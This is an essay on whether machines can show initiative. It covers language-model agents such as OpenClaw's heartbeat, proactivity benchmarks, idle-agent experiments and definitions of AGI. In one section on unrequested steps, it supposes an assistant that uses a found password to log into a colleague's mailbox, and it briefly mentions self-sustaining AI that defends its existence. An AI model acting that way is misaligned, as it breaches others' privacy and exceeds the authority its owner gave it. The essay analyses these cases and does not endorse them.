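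They accept that people still set most of the goals of AI systems, but don't think AI systems inherently require this. They also think the old view that programs can produce only what people put into them is increasingly out of date. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, improved as its developers removed human input. It didn't choose to play chess, so this is better evidence about how a machine can pursue a goal than about where its goals come from.

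Chai and Railton agree with the biologists that the earliest agents had to stay alive and reproduce. But agency may have begun with survival without always depending on it. Similarly, feathers probably kept dinosaurs warm before any of them flew, but a wing doesn't have to keep its owner warm to be a wing.

Roli and colleagues recognise that observation may never separate real agency from a good imitation. Their example, taken from the writer Douglas Hofstadter, is a dot of light in a San Francisco museum that seemed to dodge visitors' hands on purpose but only followed a simple feedback rule. They reply that organisms also maintain and repair themselves, and that their theory explains these abilities together with agency. This is a good reason to use the theory in biology, but it doesn't show that a machine which plans, learns and pursues goals, but can't repair itself, is only imitating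 an agent.

The sponge larva will die if it never finds a place to settle, whereas the vacuum cleaner will still work if it never finds any dust. Chai and Railton could agree with Jaeger on these facts and on everything else that anyone might measure about the two, but they would still call both of them agents, and Jaeger would count only the larva. Their disagreement doesn't affect predictions about whether the vacuum cleaner will start up during the night, but it does matter to whether throwing the vacuum cleaner away would be bad for it.

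## How language-model agents come to act without a prompt

The vacuum cleaner can start up during the night because its own program keeps running and checking. A language model can't, because it computes only when another program calls it. It is a large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next piece of text. Yet assistants that use language models now send people unrequested messages. These assistants are a good test case for the claim that machines only react, because an engineer can trace the steps that led to such a message.

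### Calls and loops

To produce a sentence, a program calls the model to get probabilities for possible continuations, adds one of the likelier ones to the text and calls the model again. Nothing happens in the model between calls, so the probabilities would be the same after five months as after one second, unless the text included the date. The output depends only on the current input and some chance in choosing the continuation, so the model by itself is purely reactive.

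A language-model agent is a language model in a loop with tools. When the model's output includes a request, such as a search of a calendar, a program carries out the search, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again with the longer text. In simplified form:

outputₙ = M(textₙ)

textₙ₊₁ = textₙ + outputₙ + resultₙ

M is the model, and the plus signs mean joining pieces of text end to end. The text serves as the agent's internal state. By the tenth call, most of it may be the model's earlier output and the results of its requests. The user's original request is still at the top, but it explains less and less of why the agent opens one file rather than another.

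Most agents leave this loop when the model answers without making a further request. After that, the agent does nothing until a user, a timer or an outside event triggers another call to the model.

### A message about a cello lesson

OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that people run on their own computers and talk to through chat apps such as Telegram and WhatsApp. In the April 2026 version, a program sent the model a standard prompt every thirty minutes by default, in place of a user's message. The developers named this a heartbeat. The prompt instructed the model to read a checklist file if there was one, follow it strictly, and not infer old tasks from earlier chats. If nothing needed attention, the model was to reply with a fixed code word, and the program would then send nothing to the user.

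Suppose the bookkeeper uses this assistant. At 10.12 his cello teacher emails to move Thursday's lesson to three o'clock. At 10.30 the assistant sends a message to his phone warning him that the new time clashes with a client meeting, though he hadn't asked about Thursday.

The program first called the model at 10.30 because half an hour had passed since the previous check. The model asked for his new emails because his checklist included a line about scanning the inbox for anything urgent. On the second call it asked for Thursday's calendar, and on the third it wrote the message. The program treated the message as an alert because the text did not contain the code word. By default, this version ran its checks but delivered nothing, but he had set it to send alerts to the chat he used last, so the message reached his phone.

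| Cause | What it explains | Who supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | Why the check began at 10.30 | The developers, by default |
| Standard prompt | Why the model looked for things that needed attention | The developers |
| Checklist | Why it looked in the inbox | The bookkeeper |
| Email and calendar | Why it mentioned Thursday | The teacher and the bookkeeper |
| Training | Why it treated a clash as worth mentioning | The company that trained the model |
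| Delivery setting | Why the alert reached his phone | The bookkeeper |

If the bookkeeper had set the timer to an hour, he might have received the same warning at eleven. If the teacher hadn't written, the model would probably have returned the code word. An agent's memory also affects what it can notice. To save money, an owner can run each check in a fresh session without the earlier conversation. OpenClaw estimates that this can reduce the input from about 100,000 tokens (words or parts of words) to between 2,000 and 5,000. But if the bookkeeper had mentioned the client meeting in conversation and not put it in his calendar, an agent in a fresh session wouldn't know about the clash.

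The email was an outside event, but the timer started the check, eighteen minutes after the email arrived. OpenClaw can also start an agent when an email arrives, as its *Automation* describes, and in that case the email would be a stimulus in the narrow sense. The bookkeeper would get the same warning a little sooner and might not know whether the timer or the email had triggered it.

The model was therefore prompted to give the warning, though not by him. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes a feature similar to OpenClaw's in an assistant called Hermes, where the timed prompt also enters the conversation as an ordinary user message. As with the nightly backup, whether the timer is an outside stimulus depends on whether one counts it as part of the agent.

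The model has more room to choose when the bookkeeper hasn't written a checklist. In the April version, the check still ran if the file was missing, and the model had to decide what deserved attention. An owner could also let the agent rewrite the checklist whenever it became stale. The agent could then follow an instruction at eleven that it had written itself at half past ten and that the owner hadn't chosen.

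### How OpenClaw changed during 2026

The developers changed how much they left to the model several times in 2026. In January, when some of the software was still called Clawdbot, the default prompt asked the model to consider outstanding tasks and, as OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026) records, included the line "Checkup sometimes on your human". A model with that prompt could send a friendly message at two in the afternoon although nothing had happened. The developers had still asked for friendly messages in general, but they let the model choose when to send them.

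By April the default prompt no longer contained that line. By October, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the default was to stay quiet unless something needed attention. An owner who wanted regular inbox reviews or an occasional friendly message had to set up a scheduled job.

For a while, OpenClaw also offered a more ambitious feature, which inferred follow-ups from ordinary conversation if the owner allowed it. OpenClaw called these follow-ups inferred commitments and delivered them through the heartbeat when they were due. For example, if the bookkeeper mentioned on Monday that he was nervous about playing for his teacher on Thursday, the agent might ask him on Thursday evening how it had gone, even though he had set no reminder and no checklist mentioned the lesson. The developers removed the feature in version 2026.8.1 and advised people to schedule explicit jobs instead.

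By November they had retired the separate heartbeat too. OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* describes how existing heartbeats became ordinary scheduled jobs that the owner can edit or delete. A new installation gets one job called "Proactive check", which by default runs every thirty minutes when the agent is idle. If the owner deletes it, the software doesn't recreate it.

These changes gave owners more control over when the agent acts and what it looks for. The same model could appear to have a lot of initiative with the January prompt and very little with the October one, so judging a model's capacity for initiative from one product's default settings would be a mistake.

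In the October version, a background command could also wake the agent when it finished, even if the owner had switched off the regular timed checks. Suppose the agent starts a long file conversion at ten and the computer completes it at 10.40. The completion is an event outside the model that prompts it to act, but Dewey's complaint about the reflex arc applies because the agent's own earlier action produced that stimulus.

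### Commanded, triggered or proactive

João Dias Ferreira, of the company Wyrde AI, has proposed a definition that can be tried on the bookkeeper's message. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, calls behaviour proactive if it meets two conditions: no current instruction prompted it, and the agent's assessment of the situation showed that a decision was due now. In simplified form:

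not commanded(b) and λ > ϑ

Here b is the behaviour, the readiness λ measures how strongly one of the agent's commitments needs attention, and ϑ is a threshold that depends on the context. A risk of harm lowers the threshold, while the disruption caused by an interruption raises it. Suppose the clash on Thursday gives a readiness of 0.6. On a quiet morning the threshold might be 0.4, so the agent would consider what to do. If the bookkeeper were on the phone to a client, the threshold might be 0.8, and the agent would wait.

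For Ferreira, an instruction must come from somebody with authority over the agent and direct it to act now. A rule adopted earlier authorises later behaviour but doesn't command it. An email from a stranger demanding an urgent payment isn't an instruction, because the stranger has no authority over the agent. The email is only evidence about the situation, probably of a scam.

Ferreira also allows for behaviour that is neither commanded nor proactive. Behaviour is triggered if a timer or sensor directly produces a fixed response, as in a thermostat. If a timer only prompts the agent to assess the situation, what the agent does next can still be proactive. A scheduled job that sends the bookkeeper the same greeting every morning at eight would be triggered, while the warning at 10.30 might be proactive.

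Whether it was depends on how one reads the heartbeat prompt. The prompt appeared in the user's place and looked like a current instruction to follow the checklist, so on one reading the warning was commanded. But the bookkeeper wrote the checklist weeks earlier and gave no instruction that morning. On the second reading, he had adopted a standing rule, and the software only reminded the model of it. The second reading fits Ferreira's distinctions better, at least if the agent includes the timer and the program that sends the prompt. If the agent is the model alone, the prompt comes from outside it and the first reading is hard to avoid.

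The second condition also needs checking. OpenClaw's documentation describes a model judging whether something needs attention, with no number for readiness and no adjustable threshold. Ferreira's theory doesn't require an explicit number, but the judgement has to respond to the context. The test that distinguished the two hiking robots would work here too. Somebody could send the same email with an added note that the bookkeeper has given up the cello, and see whether the warning still comes. The April version's quiet hours wouldn't be evidence of judgement, because the program enforced them by a fixed rule.

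Ferreira's definition allows for outside stimuli. In one of his examples, an assistant overhears a colleague ask its user for a revised report by Friday, and the user agrees. The assistant records the obligation, sets aside time to prepare and drafts an outline, then waits for a break in the conversation before mentioning any of this. It does not send the report, because it has no permission to. The conversation was a stimulus in the narrow sense that it set off the assistant's work, but nobody instructed the assistant. Ferreira therefore distinguishes acting on a command from acting on one's own assessment. Someone who wants initiative to mean acting with no outside cause will find the definition too weak, but it identifies something that an assistant's owner would notice and care about.

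Like Grosinger, Ferreira distinguishes deciding to wait from finding nothing to decide, though the bookkeeper would hear nothing in either case. The October version of OpenClaw could record part of this difference, because the model could return a meaningful result and mark it not to trigger a notification. The program would then keep that result for the next conversation.

### How often the help is unwanted

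Researchers have also tested whether language models can tell when help is wanted. *Proactive Agent* (Lu et al., 2024) introduced an early benchmark built from records of people's computer activity, such as typing and browsing. A model received a series of events and had to propose a task or stay silent. People judged some of the proposals, and the researchers trained another model to imitate those judgements and score the rest.

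Their best result came from a small open model that they trained further for this purpose. It offered help every time the user needed it, a recall of 100%. But only 49.8% of its offers were ones that the user would have accepted, which is its precision. The other half were false alarms. The researchers combined the two figures in a standard score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

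F1 = 2 × 0.498 × 1 / (0.498 + 1) = 0.66

The score of 0.66 makes the agent's behaviour seem better than it is. An agent that offered help after every event would also have perfect recall. An assistant that checks every half hour from nine in the morning until ten at night has about twenty-six chances a day to interrupt. If it sends ten messages and half are unwelcome, its owner gets five useless messages a day.

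Later benchmarks made the task more realistic. *ContextAgent* (Yang et al., 2025) tested assistants that draw on images and sound from wearable devices, using 1,000 cases from nine everyday settings. *Beyond Reactivity* (Pasternak et al., 2025) gave agents a worker's documents and messages containing a problem that nobody had pointed out. The agents had to find the problem, work out its cause, and choose and carry out a suitable fix. The best models tested, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, did all of this in 40% of cases. Much stronger models have appeared since, so that figure is a poor guide to what agents could do by late 2026. Patel and Chernova's simulated households also give reason for caution about any score based on fixed records.

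In all of these tests, the experimenters decide when to call the model. The tests measure how well the model recognises an occasion to act and what it does in response, but a high score wouldn't show that it can start anything without being called.

The test also usually supplies the goals. Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026), in *Position*, reviewed proactive systems that predict what a user will need, pursue long tasks, or negotiate with the user over who should act. They argue that nearly all of these systems choose actions within a task that somebody has already framed. An assistant that spots a clash in the bookkeeper's calendar already has calendars and appointments to work with. Pointing out that he has never insured his cello would go further, if he had never thought about insurance and nobody had put it on a checklist. Kaur and colleagues found that existing systems support this kind of help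 only partly, if at all. They classified other people's work rather than running an experiment, and a general-purpose model with a broad enough prompt might well mention the insurance.

### Agents with nothing to do

One way to find out what a model would choose to do is to give it no task. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, put six models in a loop that fed the text from each cycle into the next. The agents could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who normally replied only when an agent wrote first. They could not run code or otherwise act on the outside world. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

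Szeider found that some agents set themselves a project and worked on it, some designed experiments on themselves, and others wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

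One of the o3 agents began by reviewing what it already knew about ant colonies. Ants mark good routes with scent, and programmers have long used a similar method to search for short paths. In the third cycle the agent proposed adding a negative scent to mark bad routes. It then worked out some of the mathematics and wrote a program to test the idea. It couldn't run the program, so in the last cycle it went through the code step by step and found four bugs. Nobody had mentioned ants to the agent, and it based each stage on notes it had left for itself.

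A Gemini agent wrote down a prediction that its first action in the ninth cycle would be to message the operator about predictability. When the cycle began, it read its stored description of itself instead. It counted the prediction as false and predicted more loosely that next time it would start with some kind of reflection.

The agents had a prompt, which they received again at the start of every cycle, although Szeider describes this behaviour as unprompted. The prompt described each of them as a "task-free agent designed for continuous exploration" and said that it must "proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that did nothing would have been disobeying. It also explained that the agent existed in cycles and had a lasting memory, and it offered no other subject, so it isn't surprising that eleven of the eighteen agents chose to examine themselves.

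The operator influenced some runs too. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator replied that the aim was to see what emerges when an agent is free to investigate what interests it, and the agent then chose emergence as its first topic. An Opus agent asked what it would mean to win the game it thought it was playing with the operator. The operator replied that the game couldn't be infinite because he was mortal, and the agent ended its run by writing about how limits create meaning.

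All the models had the same prompt, so it can't explain why GPT-5 and o3 produced projects every time and Opus never did. Szeider thinks training is the most likely explanation, and that seems right, although the models also had somewhat different settings, including limits on output length. Szeider set the randomness of word choice low or at zero, which might have made each model's three runs more alike. But Grok, with randomness set to zero, still produced a different pattern each time, perhaps because small differences early in a run can grow when each cycle starts from the last one's output.

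Each model was run only three times, and all eighteen runs used the same prompt. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with a prompt that permits the agent to do nothing, and with another that gives it a specific role, such as night manager of a warehouse. If Opus still turned to philosophy in that role, that would be better evidence that the tendency comes from the model rather than from the prompt.

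The agent in the ant project is like the graduate student, if her adviser had told her to find a thesis topic and left the room. She didn't decide that there should be a thesis, but the topic could still be her own, and one her adviser might never have thought of.

### Who sets the aims

In companies that use agents for serious work, people mostly choose the topic too. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In its post *Research acceleration*, it added that "people still set our research priorities". Such an agent may choose its own methods for days at a time, but it works on a question that somebody gave it.

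Anthropic published a different kind of figure that month in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. It rated its model Claude as leading 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, though humans still supervised this work. Both companies were describing their own products, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so outsiders have reason to treat the figure with some care.

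The two statements are compatible. An experienced builder may lead the work on a new kitchen without having decided that the owners need one. If Claude leads a piece of research, it may be making many decisions that a person would have made a year earlier, and some of these could set smaller goals. That would be a substantial change in who does the thinking, but it wouldn't show that Claude had decided that better AI systems were worth building.

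People also set priorities for each other. A junior researcher whose manager chooses all her projects still has initiative, and may use it at weekends or by changing jobs. An agent that runs only on its company's tasks has no free time to show what it would do without them, which is one reason to improve experiments like Szeider's.

### A step that nobody asked for

In several incidents in 2026, language-model agents took steps nobody had asked for while working on assigned tasks. Whether this counts as initiative depends partly on whether an agent can show initiative by choosing only the means to a goal someone else set.

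Suppose the bookkeeper asks his assistant to get a supplier's receipt by noon, and the supplier's website is down. Without being asked, the assistant could write to the supplier's office, and the bookkeeper would be grateful. It could also find a colleague's password in an old file, log in to her mailbox and take a copy from there, again without being asked, but he would be appalled.

Ferreira counts behaviour as commanded if the agent chooses it to carry out a current instruction. By that standard both steps were commanded, even the one that the bookkeeper would have forbidden. Ferreira adds that an instruction never extends an agent's authority, so reading the colleague's mail would still be a violation. This standard correctly traces the goal to the bookkeeper, but "commanded" is an odd word for the break-in because it suggests that the bookkeeper also thought of using the password, when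 the plan was the assistant's.

Such cases are easier to classify with a model that Kaur and colleagues take from research on organisations. In this model, each role has a core of prescribed duties, where employees should follow the rules. Around the core is a zone where they can use their discretion, because others can still correct their mistakes. Anything beyond that zone is overreach. On this view, writing to the supplier's office and logging in to the mailbox are both initiative, but the first falls in the discretionary zone and the second is overreach, which can get an employee dismissed.

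So an assistant that chooses a means nobody requested can show initiative in the ordinary sense, the kind employers praise or discipline. The assistant began a course of action that no instruction described. It was responding to an outside event, the broken website, but that event explains only why it needed another route, not why it chose the mailbox. If it chose the mailbox only to get the receipt, it still does not meet the stronger requirement that an agent generate its own goals. As in the devaluation experiments, the bookkeeper could check this by telling the assistant that he no longer needs the receipt and seeing whether it stops.

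## Definitions of strong AI that require initiative

Most definitions of strong AI don't require initiative, though an employer may praise an assistant that works out for itself how to find a receipt. A few definitions do include initiative, explicitly or implicitly, but they disagree on what it is.

### Turing's definition

Turing came close to making initiative part of intelligence. In his 1948 report *Intelligent Machinery*, he wrote that an infant's mind must acquire both discipline and initiative to become intelligent. He considered a universal machine, which can carry out any procedure that people know how to write down, an extreme case of discipline. He thought intelligence required more than discipline and wrote, "That which is required in addition we call initiative", adding that this would have to serve as a definition.

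This definition uses "initiative" as the name for whatever else a machine needs to be intelligent, so an intelligent machine must have initiative by definition. An engineer can't learn from this what to build. Turing saw this, and said the task was to find out what this extra thing is in people and copy it in machines.

Turing's own suggestion was search. He thought a typical problem that calls for initiative has the form "find a number n such that" something is true. This form covers more than arithmetic. Programs can be numbered, so looking for a program that does a certain job can also be a search for a number. The crudest method is to try every number in order. For example, someone looking for a positive number whose square ends in 21 could start at 1 and would succeed on the eleventh attempt, because 11 squared is 121. Someone who notices that only numbers ending in 1 or 9 have squares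 ending in 1 would try 1, 9 and 11, and succeed on the third attempt.

Turing had worked on a similar contrast in mathematics. In *The New Machine*, Numerico quotes a 1940 letter in which Turing preferred to find a proof by "hitting on one and then checking up to see that it is right", instead of searching a list of all proofs. Such a guess may be wrong. Numerico reads Turing's 1948 report as a choice between a perfectly disciplined machine and one that has some initiative but may make mistakes.

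The report also describes a P-type machine, whose instructions have gaps. When the machine reaches a gap, it picks an action at random and uses it provisionally. A "pain" signal from the trainer cancels the choice, and a "pleasure" signal makes it permanent. Numerico points out that the judgement of which actions are good comes from outside the machine.

Search has the same limit. The problem specifies what to find, and the machine shows initiative only in how cleverly it finds it. A chess program has a great deal of initiative in this sense, though it does not choose whether to play chess. If this is what intelligence needs beyond obedience, machines have had some of it for decades, and critics who say that machines only react must mean that they lack something else.

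### The Lovelace test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a test based on Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything. They thought that Turing's own test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, encouraged programmers to build tricks. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it meets three conditions:

- It produces some output, such as a story.
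- The output is not a fluke caused by a hardware fault, and the machine can repeat the process that led to it.
- The machine's designer, or somebody with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the machine produced it.

Bringsjord and Ferrucci built Brutus, a program that wrote short stories about betrayal. Brutus fails the Lovelace Test because they could explain how it produced each story.

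The third condition depends as much on the designer's knowledge as on the machine. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, used simulated evolution to wire a chip so that it could tell a low tone from a high one. The finished circuit included parts with no obvious connection to its output, but it worked less well when he disabled them. At first he could not fully explain the circuit. He and a colleague later worked out much of how it worked, although the chip had not changed. Bringsjord and colleagues could say that the chip never passed, since somebody with enough time could explain it. In that case, nobody could be sure that any machine had passed, because an explanation might be found later.

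Large neural networks raise the same difficulty. Their makers can explain in general how training adjusts a model, but often can't trace how it came to write a particular sentence. Whether the model passes depends on how detailed the explanation must be.

It is also unclear why a result must be inexplicable for a machine to have originated it. If neuroscientists one day explain how a composer came to write a tune, few people will conclude that she didn't write it. Passing the Lovelace test also doesn't show that a machine started the work on its own. Thompson's chip did nothing until somebody played it a tone, and a program that passed with a brilliant story might have written it only because someone asked for one. Like Turing's reply about surprise, the test has much more to do with who deserves credit for a result than with who began the work.

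### Strong AI as having a mind

Searle defined strong AI as the claim that a computer with the right program is itself a mind, and "can be literally said to understand and have other cognitive states". This definition doesn't require initiative. Searle distinguished strong AI from weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind. He introduced the definition to argue that strong AI is false.

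In Searle's best-known argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rules, copies out other characters and passes them back. His answers read like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand either, because it also only manipulates symbols by rule.

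The man in Searle's Chinese room only answers questions, but he would understand no more Chinese if he sometimes spoke first. The rule book could tell him to pass out a question of his own whenever the clock strikes, or to change the subject when the conversation has gone on too long, and he could follow these instructions without knowing what the symbols mean. Searle gave a similar answer to critics who suggested putting the computer in a robot that could see and move about. He said the man could be inside the robot, working with symbols that came from a camera and sending out others that moved its arms, without knowing what any of them meant.

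So a machine could start many actions on its own and still not be strong AI in Searle's sense. In principle, it could also have a mind and never start anything. For example, a person who lies still and listens to a story understands it, even if he has no wish to act on it.

In his doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Replicating cognitive self-sufficiency to realize computational self-sufficiency in Artificial General Intelligence models*, Kyambadde (2023) argues that people direct themselves with the help of experiences such as hunger and pleasure. In his example, a person feels hungry, sees an apple, remembers enjoying apples, and eats it. A robot might find and process the same apple, but its designer decided what counts as an apple and why the robot should look for one, so the designer deserves most of the credit for solving the problem. Kyambadde calls what the person has "computational self-sufficiency"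 and counts self-sufficiency among the conditions for general intelligence.

His case for including experience is mostly that every general intelligence we know of has it. He admits that general intelligence might be possible without it, but thinks an engineer who ignores it is taking a risk. This is a reasonable argument for looking at experience, but a weaker one for calling it necessary, because the general intelligences we know of also share traits that intelligence may not require, such as having a body temperature.

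Kyambadde also wants engineers to reproduce what hunger does for an animal, not to make a machine that feels hungry. A robot whose drive to recharge changes what it values would already have part of that function, even if it felt nothing. If the function is enough, his condition no longer depends on experience. And if the person deserves *full* credit because her hunger is her own, Strawson's regress applies, since she didn't choose to be hungry or to like apples.

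### Strong AI as general ability

Definitions of AGI usually list what a machine must be able to do. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) compares nine definitions of AGI or related ideas. One requires a machine to do the cognitive tasks that people typically can, and another requires it to learn as broad a range of tasks as a person can. None of the nine, as quoted there, includes the word "initiative".

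OpenAI's charter comes nearest to requiring initiative. It defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". But engineers call a translation program autonomous if it works all week without supervision, even if it translates only the documents people send it. "Highly autonomous" therefore needn't mean that the system decides what to work on.

The rest of the charter's definition may require initiative indirectly. Some valuable work consists largely of noticing needs or problems that nobody has pointed out, as when a shopkeeper sees that a street has no bakery or an engineer suspects a fault in a bridge that has passed its inspections. A machine that outperformed people at this work would need something like their initiative. But the definition requires a machine to outperform people only at "most" work, so a machine could qualify without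 being able to do work of this kind.

The entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman, whose proposal is also among the nine, suggests giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it can turn that into $1,000,000 in several months. This would be a demanding test of initiative in choosing means, because the tester sets the aim and the machine has to choose nearly everything else, including what to sell. Morris and colleagues note that it could also encourage a machine to pursue profit and neglect everything else.

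Morris and colleagues rate AI systems by performance and generality. A "competent" AGI, for example, does at least as well as the median skilled adult at most cognitive tasks. They use a separate scale for autonomy, which describes how people and AI work together. At one of the lower levels, the AI does substantial work but only when a person calls on it, and at the highest it acts fully autonomously. Greater capability makes more autonomy possible, but people may still choose to use a capable system as a tool. They hold that a system counts as AGI because of what it could do, even if nobody has deployed it.

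Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, went into the most detail. They define AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They divide this into ten abilities, taken from a long-established theory of human intelligence, and each is worth 10% of the total score:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
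- reasoning about new problems
- working memory
- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

By this measure GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

Initiative is not on the list. Planning comes under reasoning, but it means devising steps towards a specific goal, which the tester supplies. The word "unprompted" appears in the description of one small part of long-term memory. There it means that a system that has learned somebody's preferences should keep applying them without a reminder, which takes little initiative.

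Hendrycks and colleagues define two kinds of more active AI separately from AGI. A "self-sustaining" AI can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A "recursive" AI can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They say such systems could arrive before or after AGI. A machine could therefore score 100% on their AGI scale and still do nothing until someone asked it a question.

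This may not be a flaw in the definition, since something similar happens in people. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, who had almost stopped acting on their own initiative. They could spend hours doing nothing and, by their own account, thinking of little. When someone prompted them, they behaved fairly normally, and some did well on intelligence tests. They had lost something very important, but it would be strange to say that they were intelligent only when prompted.

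### A definition that people pass and backup programs fail

A definition of strong AI that requires initiative has to specify what kind. If initiative means acting with no outside source, and the causal argument is right, then no person has it, so it can't be a requirement for human-level intelligence. Acting without a present outside prompt is too weak a requirement, because a scheduled nightly backup meets it. A useful condition would have to be stricter than the second and less strict than the first.

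The table shows how several conditions apply to cases discussed earlier. The hiking robot warned of hail, and the block-stacking robot practised whatever it was learning fastest.

| Condition | Nightly backup | Hiking robot | Block-stacking robot | Bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acts with no outside source | No | No | No | No |
| Acts without a present outside prompt | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
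| Acts on its own forecast of what somebody will need | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Forms goals that nobody set it | No | No | Yes, within limits | Yes |
| Forms and revises goals in many areas of life | No | No | No | Yes |

Adding more timers wouldn't make the backup program meet the last condition. A computer could run a thousand scheduled jobs in a thousand areas, from watering plants to paying bills, without having formed any of the goals behind them. The block-stacking robot does form goals, but only about blocks. The bookkeeper forms goals in different areas of his life. He took up the cello, might give it up if his hands became stiff, and could decide next year to stand for the town council.

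The last condition is therefore coherent and testable. A tester could give a machine new information and see whether its goals change sensibly, or cancel its assigned task and see what it does instead. Meeting the condition would be a matter of degree, because people differ in how often they take up anything new. A biologist such as Jaeger would object that nothing a machine pursues is really its goal, but that objection applies to every condition in the table except the first two.

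Language-model agents are harder to classify. The agent that invented a project about ant colonies could presumably have chosen one in economics. But its prompt included an instruction to choose something, and ten cycles are too few to show whether it would revise its goals over months, as people do.

Whether a machine needs a prompt matters less to strong AI than it seems to. Suppose two machines are equally good at working out what would be worth doing, in any area, and at revising their conclusions when they learn more. One does this only when somebody types "What now?", while the other has a scheduler that sends it the same prompt every morning. If strong AI required initiative in the sense of starting unprompted, only the second machine would qualify, and an engineer could turn the first into strong AI with one line of code. Hardly anybody who complains that machines lack initiative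 can have meant initiative in this sense.

It therefore makes sense to separate the ability to form goals from the tendency to use it unasked. Laplane's patients suggest that people, too, can have the ability without the tendency. The ability could belong in a definition of general intelligence, next to planning and reasoning, because forming goals is hard and people vary in how well they do it. The tendency is easy to add to a machine, and its absence is weak evidence of how intelligent the machine is.

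One could reply that no machine can judge what is worth doing unless it already cares about something. A model asked for a worthwhile project might only repeat what people have called worthwhile, but many people's ambitions begin the same way. Better evidence would be what the machine does when it learns that the project isn't working, and whether its reasons for changing course fit what it has found out.

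### A game without instructions

Benchmark designers have tried to test something like this ability. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and, depending on the game, can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) says the games test exploration, modelling, planning and "goal-setting", and calls the last of these a cornerstone of autonomy.

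Suppose a player finds that one key slides a blue square to the right, and that the square turns red when it touches a bar. A red outline of the same size is in the corner. She guesses that she has to turn the square red and move it into the outline. If the level ends when she does this, she was right, and she can use what she has learned on the next, harder level.

The score depends on how many moves the player needs. In simplified form, for each completed level:

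score = (human moves / AI moves)²

If a good human player needs 10 moves and an AI needs 20, the AI scores 25% for that level. If it needs 100, it scores 1%. Later levels count for more. The designers also checked that random play would solve a level at most once in 10,000 attempts.

When the benchmark came out, people could solve every game, but the best model on the official leaderboard, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. A harness is the software that connects a model to the game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can keep using earlier work.

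Astra's 99.9% is not comparable with other models' scores on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared it with the 7.8% that an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored on that harness. The fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and Sol's 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. The gap between Astra's two scores also shows how much internal state matters in this kind of game, since a model that keeps more of its earlier thinking has less to work out again at each move.

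With the Provider Adapter harness, Astra also used fewer moves than the median human player on 96% of levels. So a machine can now work out and achieve the aim of an unfamiliar game at least as efficiently as most people. This answers one common version of the complaint, that machines are helpless unless someone tells them the goal.

But the player finds a goal that the game's designers have hidden. They decided what ends each level, and the models' instructions included the sentence "Your goal is to win." *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), an earlier report by the same foundation, called the ability "goal acquisition", which describes it better than "goal-setting". Working out the goal of a game is like a new employee working out what her manager wants from a vague request. She needs intelligence to do it and saves her manager trouble, but she is still carrying out the manager's wish.

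The rules don't allow unprompted action either. Nothing in a game changes until the player moves, and the harness prompts the model for each move. A model would score zero if it ignored the red outline and set itself a goal of its own, such as arranging blue squares in a pattern.

Familiarity may help players too. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026), a study of people thinking aloud as they played, notes that both people and language models infer some of a game's rules before seeing them in action, by analogy with things they know. It suggests giving future benchmarks stranger rules, delayed effects and longer chains of subgoals. Those changes would make the hidden goal harder to reach, but the designers would still choose that goal.

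A benchmark probably can't avoid this, because a score needs a standard of success, and designers who set the standard also set the goal. A tester could remove the win condition and watch what the player does, much as Szeider did with his idle agents, but would then have no right answer to mark. A more practical test would change the rules partway through, so that the old goal no longer brought a reward, and measure how soon the player looked for another.

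ARC Prize did not claim that Astra was AGI. It said that the games have "closed-ended mechanics and goals" and don't represent the open-endedness of the real world, and that it was considering how to evaluate open-ended innovation. It defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. If choosing worthwhile goals is a skill, AGI by this definition must be able to acquire it, but the benchmark doesn't test for that yet.

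### Tools and agents

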